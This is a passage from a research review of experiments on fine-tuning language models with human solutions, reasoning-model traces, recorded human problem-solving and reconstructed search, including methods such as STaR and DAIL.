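The small differences between the human versions mean little, because a gap of 1.6 points is about four problems out of 256, and Du and colleagues report only one result for each version. The gap between 5% and 19% is much too large to dismiss this way.

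Training on the human solutions may have taught the model very little, rather than damaging it. With 20 of QwQ's traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the same model scored 5.4%, about the same as after training on the human solutions. By majority vote, training on the first human version worked about as well as training on the ordinary model solutions, so the model could still find many of the same answers but reached them less reliably.

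The ordinary solutions came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a relative of the trained model that follows instructions but is not a reasoning model. It was prompted to include doubts, trial and error, and self-correction, but its solutions contained little real exploration. Missing search therefore can't easily explain why human solutions did so much worse than these. The number of examples might explain it, since there were at least 50 times as many ordinary model solutions. But when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edited the 50 human solutions, pass@1 rose from 4.5% to as much as 10.0% with the number of examples unchanged. Although the model was told to keep the original text and add checks, the edited solutions were shorter, in one case less than half the original length. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more consistent structure.

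Adding mistakes to the solutions didn't help either. The team had the same model merge wrong attempts into its correct solutions and add a natural-sounding correction for each mistake. Qwen2.5-32B scored 11.1% after training on these, compared with 11.5% after training on the originals.

### What the reasoning traces could do without

Du and colleagues then varied QwQ's traces to find out what made them effective. Training on 50 traces that ended in wrong answers gave a score of 21.2%, slightly higher than training on correct ones. When the team deleted the ten most common phrases of reconsideration, such as "but wait", the score was 18.7%. Results were similar for harder and easier problems, and for five solutions to each of 10 problems rather than one to each of 50. Longer traces helped a little, with scores peaking at 23.3% at about 6,000 tokens. Training on only 20 traces gave 17.1%.

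Adding phrases of reconsideration to human solutions didn't help, and deleting them from QwQ's traces hardly hurt. Du and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its vocabulary. This is plausible, but all these variants of QwQ's traces kept both its search and its style, so they don't show which of the two the fine-tuned model needed.

The researchers attribute the failure of the human solutions partly to several people having written them in different styles. Fifty examples may be too few for a model to find a common pattern across those styles, whereas one model writes consistently. They didn't test this by training on a single volunteer's solutions or on traces from several reasoning models.

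A simpler possibility is that human solutions need different training settings, which the team didn't look for. They tried several settings on QwQ's 50 traces and used the best ones for every dataset. The choice made a large difference. With a learning rate ten times higher, the model trained on QwQ's traces scored only 6.5%, and with one ten times lower it scored 8.5%, not far above the model trained on human solutions.

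The result also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same reasoning traces, scored below the 11.7% of a much larger non-reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-14B scored only slightly above it. Small models may be unable to learn from so few examples, no matter who writes them.

Most importantly for this report, the human solutions did not record the search for an answer. The volunteers described their thinking at length, but the later versions rearranged existing solutions, so a "But wait..." heading marks an obstacle the author already knew how to avoid. The experiment is good evidence that presenting a finished solution as exploration is not enough, but it can't show whether a record of real human exploration would be.

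### Wrong answers in a familiar style

If an unfamiliar style is a large part of the problem, a model might learn more from a faulty solution in a familiar style than from a correct one in an unfamiliar style. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that this often happens. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times, then fine-tuned smaller models on its solutions with right answers, its solutions with wrong answers, or the human solutions that came with the dataset.

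The tests were MATH (the competition problems used in the self-correction experiments), GSM8K (school word problems), and MBPP (short programming tasks). The table gives the best percentage each model reached during training.

| Test | Model | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model-written, wrong | Model-written, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 37 | 32 | 34 |
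| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | – | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | – | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 46 | 45 | 47 |

As in Du's experiment, fine-tuning on human solutions taught the models little that prompting couldn't. With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B already scored 39% on GSM8K, and Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH.

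Checking only the final answer is a poor way to sort good demonstrations from bad ones. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of the ten solutions with right answers, four had faulty reasoning. One question asks how many ways a student can choose four courses out of six if English and at least one of the two mathematics courses must be among them. The wrong solution splits the question into the right three cases but counts 6 choices instead of 3 in two of them, and so gets 15 instead of 9. A solution marked as right counts the same case three times and gets 9 by luck.

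Training on thoroughly bad reasoning does lower scores. The team also had Gemma write solutions with invented formulas. One multiplies a ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of the number of lemons. When these flawed solutions made up a quarter of the training data and correct model-written ones made up the rest, Gemma-2-2B scored 18% on MATH, about the same as when trained on human solutions. Its score fell to 14% when the flawed solutions made up half the data and to 8% when they made up all of it.

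Chandra and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a text is by the training loss at the start of fine-tuning, which is higher when the tokens are less predictable to the model. This loss was 0.86 for human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 for all the model-written ones, including those with invented formulas. The solutions with invented formulas were as familiar as the good model-written ones but far less useful for training, so a familiar style can't make up for bad content. Training Gemma-2-2B on its own wrong solutions, which should have been the most familiar of all, raised its MATH score to only 15%, less than training on human solutions did.

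The paraphrasing experiment is the best evidence that style matters. Gemma-2-27B rewrote the human solutions, following the same logical steps. The rewriting added no search, yet scores rose in every case the team tested, by seven points on MATH for the larger Gemma model. But the rewriting may have changed more than the style. In a printed example about the area of a circle, the paraphrase states the formula πr² where the human author writes only π(1²), and it ends with the answer in the exact form the test requires. The paraphrases were also only about 3% more predictable to the model by one measure, which seems a small change for a gain of seven points.

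Some of these datasets were small. Gemma-2-27B rarely got GSM8K problems wrong, so the team had only 594 wrong solutions and cut the other sets to match. For MBPP they used 354 examples of each kind. They repeated the main MATH comparison for Gemma-2-2B five times, and the order of the results held. The averages were 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong model-written solutions and 22.3% for correct ones.

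Reporting each model's best score during training also makes some results look clearer than they are. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B reached a best score of 23% when trained on wrong model-written solutions, compared with 19% when trained on human ones. But its average score over training was lower with the wrong solutions, at 15% compared with 17%. Qwen2.5-1.5B was another exception. It could solve 53% of the MATH problems before training. Training on human solutions raised this to 56%, while training on Gemma's left it at 52% or 53%.

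### Reasoning models that teach badly

Unfamiliar style can also do harm when a text contains plenty of search. In *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, engineers at Motif Technologies (2025) added reasoning data from two other models to their own model's training. Data from seed-oss-36b raised the model's score on a programming test from 51.8% to 63.7%, while data from the much larger gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9%. The engineers suspect that gpt-oss-120b reasons in steps of a different size and complexity from their own model's, but they didn't measure this.

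*Hint Tuning* (2026) likewise found that models learned more from their own reasoning traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. *TraceForge* (2026) kept the final answers the same and changed only the system that wrote the reasoning before them. Models trained on one set of traces scored about 59% and 60% on two programming tests, while models trained on the other scored about 4% and 7%.

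These are very large effects, but the traces may have differed in more than style. *TraceForge* describes the traces written by one model, Qwen-Max, as generic narration that often restates the answer instead of deriving it. Such a trace lacks useful reasoning, however familiar its wording. The results do show that a text won't necessarily teach a model to reason just because a stronger reasoning model wrote it.

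### Filling in skipped steps

*Mind the Gap (2025)* tests the effect of skipped steps. Its example is a solution to a dice problem that applies the pigeonhole principle and uses the number 15 without explaining either. An expert can fill in the missing steps without noticing, but a model has to predict the next line from the lines before it.

The team first deleted steps from an existing set of worked solutions. In the most severe case, this reduced accuracy by up to 27.83%. Clean solutions contain no dead ends to delete, so missing steps can evidently do harm by themselves. But the gaps were artificial, and the worst were probably larger than those most authors leave.

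The team then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to find and fill gaps in solutions. They made its training data by removing up to three steps from each complete solution, so that the model could learn to put them back. They used the trained model to expand NuminaMath, a collection of 859,000 worked solutions. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six mathematics tests was 43.9% after training on the original collection and 49.7% after training on the expanded one. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average rose from 52.9% to 56.3%.

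A language model wrote the new steps, so the expanded solutions also contained more text resembling what models already write. To test whether such text alone improved scores, the team had a similar model add steps at random places. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised the average by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 when the steps filled the gaps. The result was less clear for Llama-3.1-8B, where steps at random places improved the score on one set of olympiad problems by more than filling the gaps did, and produced most of the gain from filling the gaps on another competition test. Filling gaps probably helps, but some of the improvement may come from the style of the added text.

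### Training on the test answers

Fine-tuning a model on human solutions to a test's problems can at first lower its accuracy on that test. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the human solutions to GSM8K's own test problems. After one full pass through the solutions, the model's accuracy on those same problems had dropped. It recovered later, when the model began to memorise the solutions.

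In their example, the tallest of three trees is 108 feet high, the middle one is 6 feet shorter than half of that, and the smallest is a quarter as high as the middle one. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote that half of 108 is 54, that 54 − 6 is 48, and that a quarter of 48 is 12. The human solution combines the first two operations in one line, (108/2) − 6 = 48. After fine-tuning, the model copied this compact form but made an arithmetic error, writing 108/2 − 6 = 60 and giving the final answer as 15.

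Missing search is an unlikely cause of the drop, because problems this easy take hardly any search to solve. Skipped steps fit the example better. The model had needed a separate line to work out half of 108, and in the human style it no longer wrote that line. But this is one example from a very small model, and the drop may have had other causes.

Hübotter's team saw a sharper drop with text that shows a lot of search. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on QwQ-32B's long reasoning traces for problems from two competitions and tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy fell almost to zero and took hundreds of training steps to start rising. After 200 steps, it imitated the second-guessing in the traces without the reasoning, and in one attempt it wrote "actually" over and over. The team attributes the drop to the difference between the traces and the model's usual output. The work on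 DAIL, a method that rewrites expert solutions before training, also started from the finding that fine-tuning directly on such solutions lowered performance.

Early drops like these are a reason to be cautious about Du's result. The team stopped training after 50 steps, which suited QwQ's traces. A longer run on the human solutions might have given a different result, although with only 50 examples the model might just have memorised them.

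### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

Fine-tuning on polished solutions can also remove a model's existing habit of searching. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each training answer contained an explanation and a conclusion but had nothing in the separate section where these models normally write their reasoning. They then measured how often the models still produced a complete, non-empty reasoning section.

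After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid reasoning altogether on new chemistry questions. Their accuracy still rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who looked only at the answers would have seen an improvement. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, Qwen3-8B produced valid reasoning for 60% of the questions. It answered 98% of those correctly but only 80% of all the questions, which implies an accuracy of about 53% where valid reasoning was missing. Some of the difference between 98% and 53% may arise because the model failed to produce valid reasoning on harder questions.

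The collapse depended on how the training text represented the missing reasoning. Some versions included an empty reasoning section, and others omitted the section. Llama-R1-8B lost all valid reasoning on chemistry questions when the section was absent, but kept 71% when it was present and empty. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the empty section did more harm.

A small change to training prevented much of the loss of reasoning, with the same explanations and conclusions in the training data. Twist and colleagues kept the empty reasoning section in the text but excluded it from the training loss, so the models were not trained to leave it blank. Llama-R1-8B then kept valid reasoning on 62% of chemistry questions, and Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept nearly all of theirs on mathematics and programming. A polished solution therefore need not displace a model's search if training treats it as the text that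 follows the reasoning. POPE, a reinforcement learning method, goes further by giving the model part of a human solution as a hint.

Adding the missing reasoning was a less reliable remedy. Three of the models kept their reasoning well after training on traces that GPT-5-mini wrote for the chemistry questions. But after the same training, Olmo-3-7B produced valid reasoning on only 22% of GSM8K questions, fewer than with any other method, mostly because its own traces were unfinished. All these figures come from samples of 256 questions and two training runs, and they measure only whether reasoning is present, not its quality.

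Reasoning that a model has learned from a few problems may be especially easy to lose. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), one version of a model learned to reason from repeated practice on 575 problems and another from 4,441. Both scored about 73% on AIME problems. After further training on ordinary instructions, the version trained on 575 problems fell to 11.0%, while the other rose to 78.0%. Du's team produced a reasoning model from only 50 traces, but they didn't test whether it would still reason well after more training.

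### Separating the three explanations

Human solutions differ from a reasoning model's traces in search, skipped steps and style, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. A better test of whether search matters would compare two texts written by language models, one with the search and one without it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance? (2025)* comes close. The team fine-tuned four models to answer questions about the timing of events, using DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning traces, summaries of these traces, or explanations of them written afterwards. The raw traces led to the highest accuracy in every model except Qwen3-8B.

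Human authorship can't explain this result, so it supports the view that the search itself is useful. But a summary also skips steps, and an explanation may differ from the raw trace in style. The next table lists what changed in this and the other main comparisons.

| Comparison | Source | Search | Skipped steps | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions and QwQ's traces | Du and colleagues | Differs | Differ | Differs |
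| Human solutions and paraphrases of them | Chandra and colleagues | Little in either | Nearly the same | Differs |
| Solutions with and without gaps filled | *Mind the Gap* | Little in either | Differ | Differs slightly |
| Raw traces and later explanations | *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* | Differs | Probably differ | May differ |

The paraphrases and the filled gaps are the most informative, because both improved results without adding search. Missing search therefore can't be the only reason models learn poorly from human solutions, and on easy problems such as those in GSM8K it may not be an important one. The evidence that search matters on hard problems is less direct. In Du's experiment, a close relative of the trained model wrote the ordinary model solutions, so their style should have been similar to the trained model's own. Yet training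 on thousands of them gave only 12%, while training on 50 of QwQ's traces gave 19%. Missing search is a natural explanation for that part of the gap, though the ordinary solutions were also less than half as long as QwQ's traces.

Human solutions can be hard for a model to predict because the phrasing is unusual, because a line follows a skipped step, or because the author has left out where a brilliant first line came from. Researchers often use a model's loss on a text to measure how close the text is to the model's own style, but a high loss can't show which of these explanations is right.

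The same difficulty affects methods that change the training instead of the text. In *RASFT*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 10,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on MATH problems from 23% to 41% but lowered its score on a set of olympiad problems from 13.2% to 10.3%. Training on the same solutions with DFT, an existing method that gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns lower probability, raised the scores to 61% and 22.4%. Much of the harm on olympiad problems evidently came from training the model to imitate low-probability tokens. But these could be unfamiliar words, the results of skipped steps, or the products of a search that the solution's author left out.

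Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that many conclusions in this field rest on correlations. A longer chain of thought, for example, may also have a different structure, come from a different model, or accompany a harder problem. An experiment to isolate the effect of including the search would need the same people to solve the same hard problems and record their dead ends as they happened. Researchers could then delete the dead ends from one copy, leave every other line unchanged, and tune the training separately for each copy. With far more than 50 problems, the difference between the two results would measure that effect.

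## Recording how people actually solve problems

Mathematicians have proposed several ways to record people's dead ends as they happen. Researchers have already gathered such records on a large scale from students learning to program and from people paid to think aloud while they solve puzzles.

### Workflows and motivated proofs

Frieder and colleagues want training data to cover the stages of mathematical work that textbooks leave out. They suggest breaking research into workflows, which are sequences of steps that specialists use repeatedly. One workflow is for bounding how fast the solution u of a differential equation can grow. The mathematician picks a quantity E that depends on u, often a kind of energy, works out its rate of change from the equation, and shows that this rate is at most some multiple of E. A standard lemma then limits how fast E can grow. For the equation u′ = −u,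 one can choose E = u². Its rate of change is 2uu′ = −2u² = −2E, so E shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t).

A training example would contain the equation, the chosen E, its rate of change, the bound and the final inequality, with connecting text. Software could generate many such examples. But mathematicians usually try several choices of E before one works, and an example that shows only the successful choice leaves out the failed attempts, as a textbook does. Longer workflows are also harder to cover, because the possible combinations grow exponentially with the number of steps.

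Frieder and colleagues also ask for motivated proofs, in which the author makes clear where each step comes from. They trace the idea to Polya. One of their examples is Cantor's theorem: a function that assigns a subset of a set X to each element of X always misses at least one subset.

The clean proof defines D as the set of all elements x that are not in f(x). If D equaled f(y) for some y, then y would be in D exactly when it was not in D, which is impossible. So D is not in the range of f. The proof is complete, but it doesn't explain why anyone would think of D.

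A search trace might begin with the empty set. That fails, because f could assign the empty set to some element. The whole of X fails for the same reason. The solver might then pick an element a and try the set of everything outside f(a). This set can't be f(a), but it could be f(b) for some other element b, so it fails too.

The motivated proof leaves out these attempts and treats the missing subset as an unknown, as in an equation:

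1. Write the subset as all x with some property P, which is still to be chosen.
2. For every element y, this subset must differ from f(y), so some element must be in one and not in the other.
3. The only element available is y itself, so try y.
4. Either y is in f(y) and lacks P, or y is not in f(y) and has P.
5. So P has to be the property of not being in f(y), which gives the set D.

A motivated proof therefore supplies the thinking that comes before the first line of a clean proof. It need not show a mistake or a recovery, though it can include an obstacle. In another of Frieder and colleagues' examples, the task is to find an inverse for 1 + x in a commutative ring where some power x^r is zero. The author tries a polynomial in x with unknown coefficients. The equations force the coefficients to alternate between 1 and −1 but also require the last one to be zero, which is a contradiction.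 The author then remembers that x^r is zero, so the term that caused the contradiction disappears if the polynomial stops at x^(r−1).

Like Polya's own examples, a motivated proof can be written long after the discovery and doesn't have to describe what anyone actually did. Frieder and colleagues conjecture that a model able to produce such proofs would generalise better to new problems, but they didn't train one to test this. The long explanations that Nvidia's volunteers gave of their thinking made poor training data, which is some reason to doubt the conjecture.

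Models can also easily write proofs that only appear motivated. When Frieder and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-preview for a motivated proof of Cantor's theorem, it introduced the crucial idea with the words "An important question arises" and gave no reason for asking it. When they tested whether models could tell motivated proofs from unmotivated ones, o1-preview was right in 52 of 54 judgements, but Llama 3.2 accepted as motivated 12 of 15 unmotivated proofs that a model had written. Both models date from 2024 and the test covered only five theorems. Still, anyone who uses models to build a large collection of motivated proofs will need to check that the proofs really are motivated.

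### Recording mathematicians at work

In *Learning the Mathematical Process*, Lance Fortnow imagined giving every mathematician a camera to record every mathematical conversation and everything they write, "especially the ideas that don't pan out". A machine learning system would then train on the transcripts. He doubted that many mathematicians would give up their privacy and time to train systems to take over their jobs. Recordings would also miss much of what happens in people's heads, so he suggested that machines instead learn as doctoral students do, from their own endless failures.

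Frieder and colleagues considered a milder version, in which researchers could follow projects from start to finish or record conversations at conferences, where mathematicians exchange ideas long before they appear in print. Both would be quite intrusive for participants, so the team recommends starting with existing recordings of lectures, seminars and panel discussions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist on the team, has posted videos in which he narrates his thoughts while solving competition problems.

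A reader of Fortnow's post commented that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had said several times that AI needs a database of failed attempts. Tao made a similar but narrower point in a 2024 interview, Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*. He said that the "really precious" data come from attempts that don't quite work but that the mathematician knows how to fix, and that people publish only the successes. When the interviewer suggested that mathematicians could register their attempts in advance, as medical researchers register trials, Tao answered that mathematics doesn't have that culture. He imagined that by about 2040, anyone who wanted funding to use an advanced AI system might have to agree to have their failures recorded, and that developers could train later systems on the records.

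His later remarks have different aims. In January 2026, Tao (2026) praised two researchers for publishing a log of AI systems' successes and failures on open problems, which he wanted in order to measure how often the systems succeed. In *Terence Tao*, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that there is too little data on how mathematics develops, because there is only one history, with perhaps a hundred stories of turning points. He suggested instead watching many small AI systems work out their own strategies for simple problems.

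Mathematicians have already left some public records of their failed attempts. In the Polymath projects, which began before modern AI, dozens of people worked on a problem together through blogs and wikis. According to an anonymous transcript of a 2026 talk by Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, these were among the few projects in which graduate students could see the dead ends that polished talks leave out. Only about 15 Polymath projects took place, and they died out partly because someone had to moderate hundreds of comments by hand.

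Formal proof projects produce records automatically. In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Terence Tao described a project in which about 50 people settled millions of small algebra problems in Lean. The contributors uploaded everything to GitHub, which stores each version of a file and who changed it. A history like this could show how a proof changed, but not what people tried on paper or deleted before uploading. Sontag would go further and keep the whole tree of conjectures, failed proofs and counterexamples in a form a computer can check. But the researcher in his example is an AI system, which can save every attempt without extra effort.

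### Millions of student programs

Programmers leave better records than mathematicians because they run their unfinished work. Alexis Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, used records from Pencil Code, a free website where students learn to program by drawing pictures, composing music and writing simple games. The records cover nine years and more than a million students. Each contains every version of a program that a student ran, in order, with the times, the program's title and an ID number for the student.

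The team trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on three kinds of data: the real histories, only the last program in each history, and artificial histories, which the team made by adding lines until each final program was complete. The team also made smaller sets of histories to match the number of unique tokens in the final programs.

Training on full histories slightly improved predictions of students' final programs. The team tested GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a model with a billion parameters, and measured how closely their programs matched what students eventually wrote using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared short sequences of words. When both the student and the title were familiar, the GPT-2 model trained on full histories did about as well as the one trained only on final programs, and its programs were more varied.

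| Test | Final programs only | Real histories, same number of unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar students and titles | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New students, familiar titles | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Familiar students, new titles | 0.042 | 0.059 |

The standard errors in the first two rows are 0.013, so these differences are not very reliable. BLEU also measures resemblance to a student's program, whether or not that program is good.

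The models trained on real histories reproduced some of the students' habits. The team measured "goal backtracking", which is how often an edit took a program further from its final version. This is looser than backtracking in a search, since a student may move away from the final version without abandoning an approach. The amount of goal backtracking in the model's histories correlated with that in the real ones. A simple classifier could also use the model's internal state to predict whether a student would backtrack later.

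To test recovery from errors, the team had the models continue the histories of unfinished programs that had failed to run, written by students outside the training data. The model trained on real histories ended with a program that ran in 60% to 64% of cases, compared with 39% to 45% for the model trained on artificial histories. The second model was at a disadvantage because it had only seen lines being added. For example, one broken program used "babyblue", a colour name that Pencil Code doesn't recognise, and adding lines after it can't fix the error.

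The team therefore made more complex artificial histories by adding or deleting lines anywhere in a program. The model trained on these still succeeded in only 40% or 41% of cases. Ross, Srivastava and colleagues think this is because the artificial edits are equally likely to fall on any line, while students are more likely to go wrong in some parts of a program, such as function definitions. If so, real records contain information about where students make mistakes, which is missing from randomly inserted errors.

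This is good evidence that real histories are better than these artificial ones for learning to repair programs. It doesn't show that real histories are better than polished solutions, because the recovery test didn't include the model trained on final programs. The test also counted any final program that ran without an error as a success, even if it was supposed to draw a snowman and drew something else.

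The models also learned a separate set of numbers for each student. When the team replaced a student's numbers with those of an experienced student who rarely backtracked, the model trained on real histories produced working programs more often, and the programs became less like those the original students wrote. A developer may therefore be able to train on the work of beginners and experts together, then have the model imitate the experts rather than copy the beginners' faults.

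### Thinking aloud

Program histories record what people did but not why. Psychologists have long tried to learn the reasons by asking people to say whatever comes into their heads while they solve a problem. These think-aloud studies usually had few participants because transcribing and analysing the recordings took so long.

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this work and ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment to date. In it, 640 people played the Game of 24, a version of Countdown in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet converted each transcript into a map of the positions the person had considered. Two of the researchers each needed over eight hours to map 50 attempts by hand, so they estimate that mapping all 4,947 usable attempts would have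 taken 816 hours. Claude mapped them in under two hours for $74, although its maps agreed with the researchers' maps somewhat less well than the two researchers' maps agreed with each other.

People tried more operations in failed attempts than in successful ones, as one would expect from a search. The map contained a subgoal, such as making a 12, in only 9% of attempts. Most subgoals were pairs of factors of 24.

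The transcripts are incomplete, however. A voice detector prompted participants to speak when they went quiet, but the team still discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because their transcripts contained nothing relevant. People may also think of subgoals more often than they mention them. *Assessing Scientific Practices in Physics Paper-based Assessments* (2021) warns that people probably think too fast to voice every thought. This is a narrower point than Fortnow's, since people may know what they are thinking but not have time to say it.

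Speaking might also change how people think. A control group that worked silently solved 53% of the puzzles, while people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance. The silent group was about seven seconds faster on average. The same puzzles were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking slowed people down without much changing how they solved the puzzles.

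Wurgaft and colleagues analysed the transcripts but didn't train a model on them. The transcripts would suit an experiment like those on Countdown, with human searches in place of a program's.

### Cost, privacy and other people's mistakes

Participants in the Game of 24 study received $6.35 each plus 10 cents for every puzzle they solved, or less than a dollar per usable transcript. Gandhi's team generated 500,000 search traces with a program. Collecting that many human transcripts at the same rate would cost over $400,000, which a large AI company could afford. Transcripts of research mathematics would be harder to collect, because few people can do it, one problem may take them weeks, and paying them more does not guarantee that they will say what they are thinking.

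Records of programming are easier to collect because the software already saves them. Ross, Srivastava and colleagues point out that programming assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot can capture the whole process of writing a program, including the failed attempts.

The same records can reveal a lot about the people who made them. The Pencil Code team received code numbers instead of students' names, but could tell from comments in the programs that some accounts belonged to whole classrooms. Their model could start imitating a new student's work after only a few of that student's programs. That could help a teacher, but an employer could use such a record to judge someone by their mistakes. Tao has said he would not want GitHub's statistics on Lean projects to count towards tenure. People who expect others to judge their failed attempts may stop recording them honestly.

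Even complete and honest records would show human mistakes, and a model may make different ones. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 think-aloud transcripts with about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when their answers were wrong. Tao similarly said in 2025 that AI-written proofs could look flawless yet contain errors that no human would make.

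A model that learns from human records might therefore learn to turn back when its reasoning becomes confused, which would not help much if its own mistakes look fluent. This is the kind of distribution mismatch that DAgger is meant to avoid. Human mistakes could still add useful variety, as GPT-4o's deliberate errors did in LEMMA. Nobody seems to have compared human failures with a model's own failures on the same problems while keeping everything else equal.

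Human records can also help models without any training. Li and colleagues worked out the order in which successful solvers usually take steps and put it into the prompt. For a moral or practical dilemma, they told the model to identify the conflicting positions, list possible resolutions, and then follow each to its consequences. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, but weaker models lost accuracy.

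### Mathematical results without a known record of failures

One objection to all these proposals is that AI systems have done very well in mathematics since the proposals were made. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. The mathematicians who set the questions chose ones unlikely to be in the training data, and the models solved more than half. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 proof by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Frieder and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing datasets supported only highly specialised systems and that fully automated ones were out of reach, a forecast that later results count heavily against.

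Developers have disclosed only parts of how these systems were trained, so it is unclear whether recorded human failures played any part. *K2-V2* (2025) gives unusually specific details about an open model that was not among the record-setting systems. The developers collected over 250 million mathematical problems and had two other models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write the reasoning. A reader of Fortnow's post quotes Google as saying that, for its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it gave Gemini general hints and a curated collection of "high-quality solutions", which sound more like polished solutions than search traces. In his interview with Tao, Lex Fridman said that AlphaProof, an earlier Google system, learned from both failed and successful Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, the attempts normally come from the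 system itself.

In OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a speaker from the company said that it takes a lot of reinforcement learning to stop models from giving up on hard problems the way people do. That explains some of the models' persistence, but not what was in their pretraining data. Frieder and colleagues note that such data include blogs and question-and-answer sites, where mathematicians sometimes discuss what went wrong. So a system can learn from human failures even if its developers never deliberately collected accounts of them.

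Tao's most recent argument for recording the process applies even if no model is trained on the records. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he urged mathematicians to describe "what worked, what didn't and how you went about it", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He argued that AI tools can now produce proofs nobody understands, and that other mathematicians are more likely to read and use a result if they can see how somebody arrived at it.

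## Reconstructing the missing search from a finished solution

Finished solutions to hard problems are much easier to collect than records of people solving them. Several teams have therefore started from known solutions and tried to generate a plausible route to each one.

The simplest way to reconstruct the missing search is rationalization, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022 as part of STaR. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts, so it can't use problems the model never solves. For these problems, developers give the model the correct answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads there. They then fine-tune the model on this reasoning without the hint, as if it had found the answer unaided. Mendes, Park and Ritter note in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) that this works on simple questions such as GSM8K word problems.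 When they tried it on hard competition problems, the model ended up worse than before training.

The central objection to all such methods is that a search written by someone who knows the answer isn't a real search.

### How hindsight distorts a search

Let x be a problem, y its solution and z a route to the solution. Among real searches that end in y, a particular route has the probability

p(z | x, y) ∝ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

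The first factor is the chance that a solver who sees only the problem would think z, and the second is the chance that z then leads to y. Developers can sample from this distribution by letting a model attempt the problem many times and keeping the attempts that reach y. They know the answer here too, but they use it only to choose among attempts the model made without seeing it, so knowing the answer does no harm in itself.

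If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, finding each successful trace takes about a million attempts. Showing the model the solution and asking for a route to it takes far less compute, but the model can then write thoughts that nobody would have had without seeing the solution. In the Countdown puzzle with 3, 4, 6 and 10 and the target 38, it might begin by looking for a 2, even though it has no reason to look for one until it has made 40.

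### Expert solutions in the model's own words

Mendes and colleagues developed Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), which starts from complete expert solutions instead of final answers alone. They designed it for collections of fewer than a thousand solutions because a new expert solution to a very hard problem can cost more than $1,000.

DAIL is designed to avoid two kinds of gap in the training text. A didactic shortcut is a step that a human author leaves out for brevity. In the paper's geometry example, the expert relies on angle AOM being acute without proving it, and the model's expanded version supplies the proof. A rationalization shortcut is a bad step that the model writes to reach an answer it has already been given. In the paper's example, the model derives a result with an irrational part and ignores that part, which leaves the correct answer. Expanding a solution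 removes didactic shortcuts but can introduce rationalization shortcuts, so DAIL has a separate stage for each.

The first stage uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees the problem and the expert solution, while the student copy sees only the problem. They write a new solution together:

1. The student proposes the next token.
2. The software looks up the probability that the teacher gives to this token.
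3. If the probability is at least 0.8, the token goes into the text.
4. Otherwise, the teacher chooses a token instead.
5. Both copies read the text so far, and the process repeats.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, having the teacher write the whole text was enough. The teacher was prompted to derive everything from scratch, as if solving the problem for the first time, and never to mention the reference solution. The resulting texts were about four times as long as the expert solutions.

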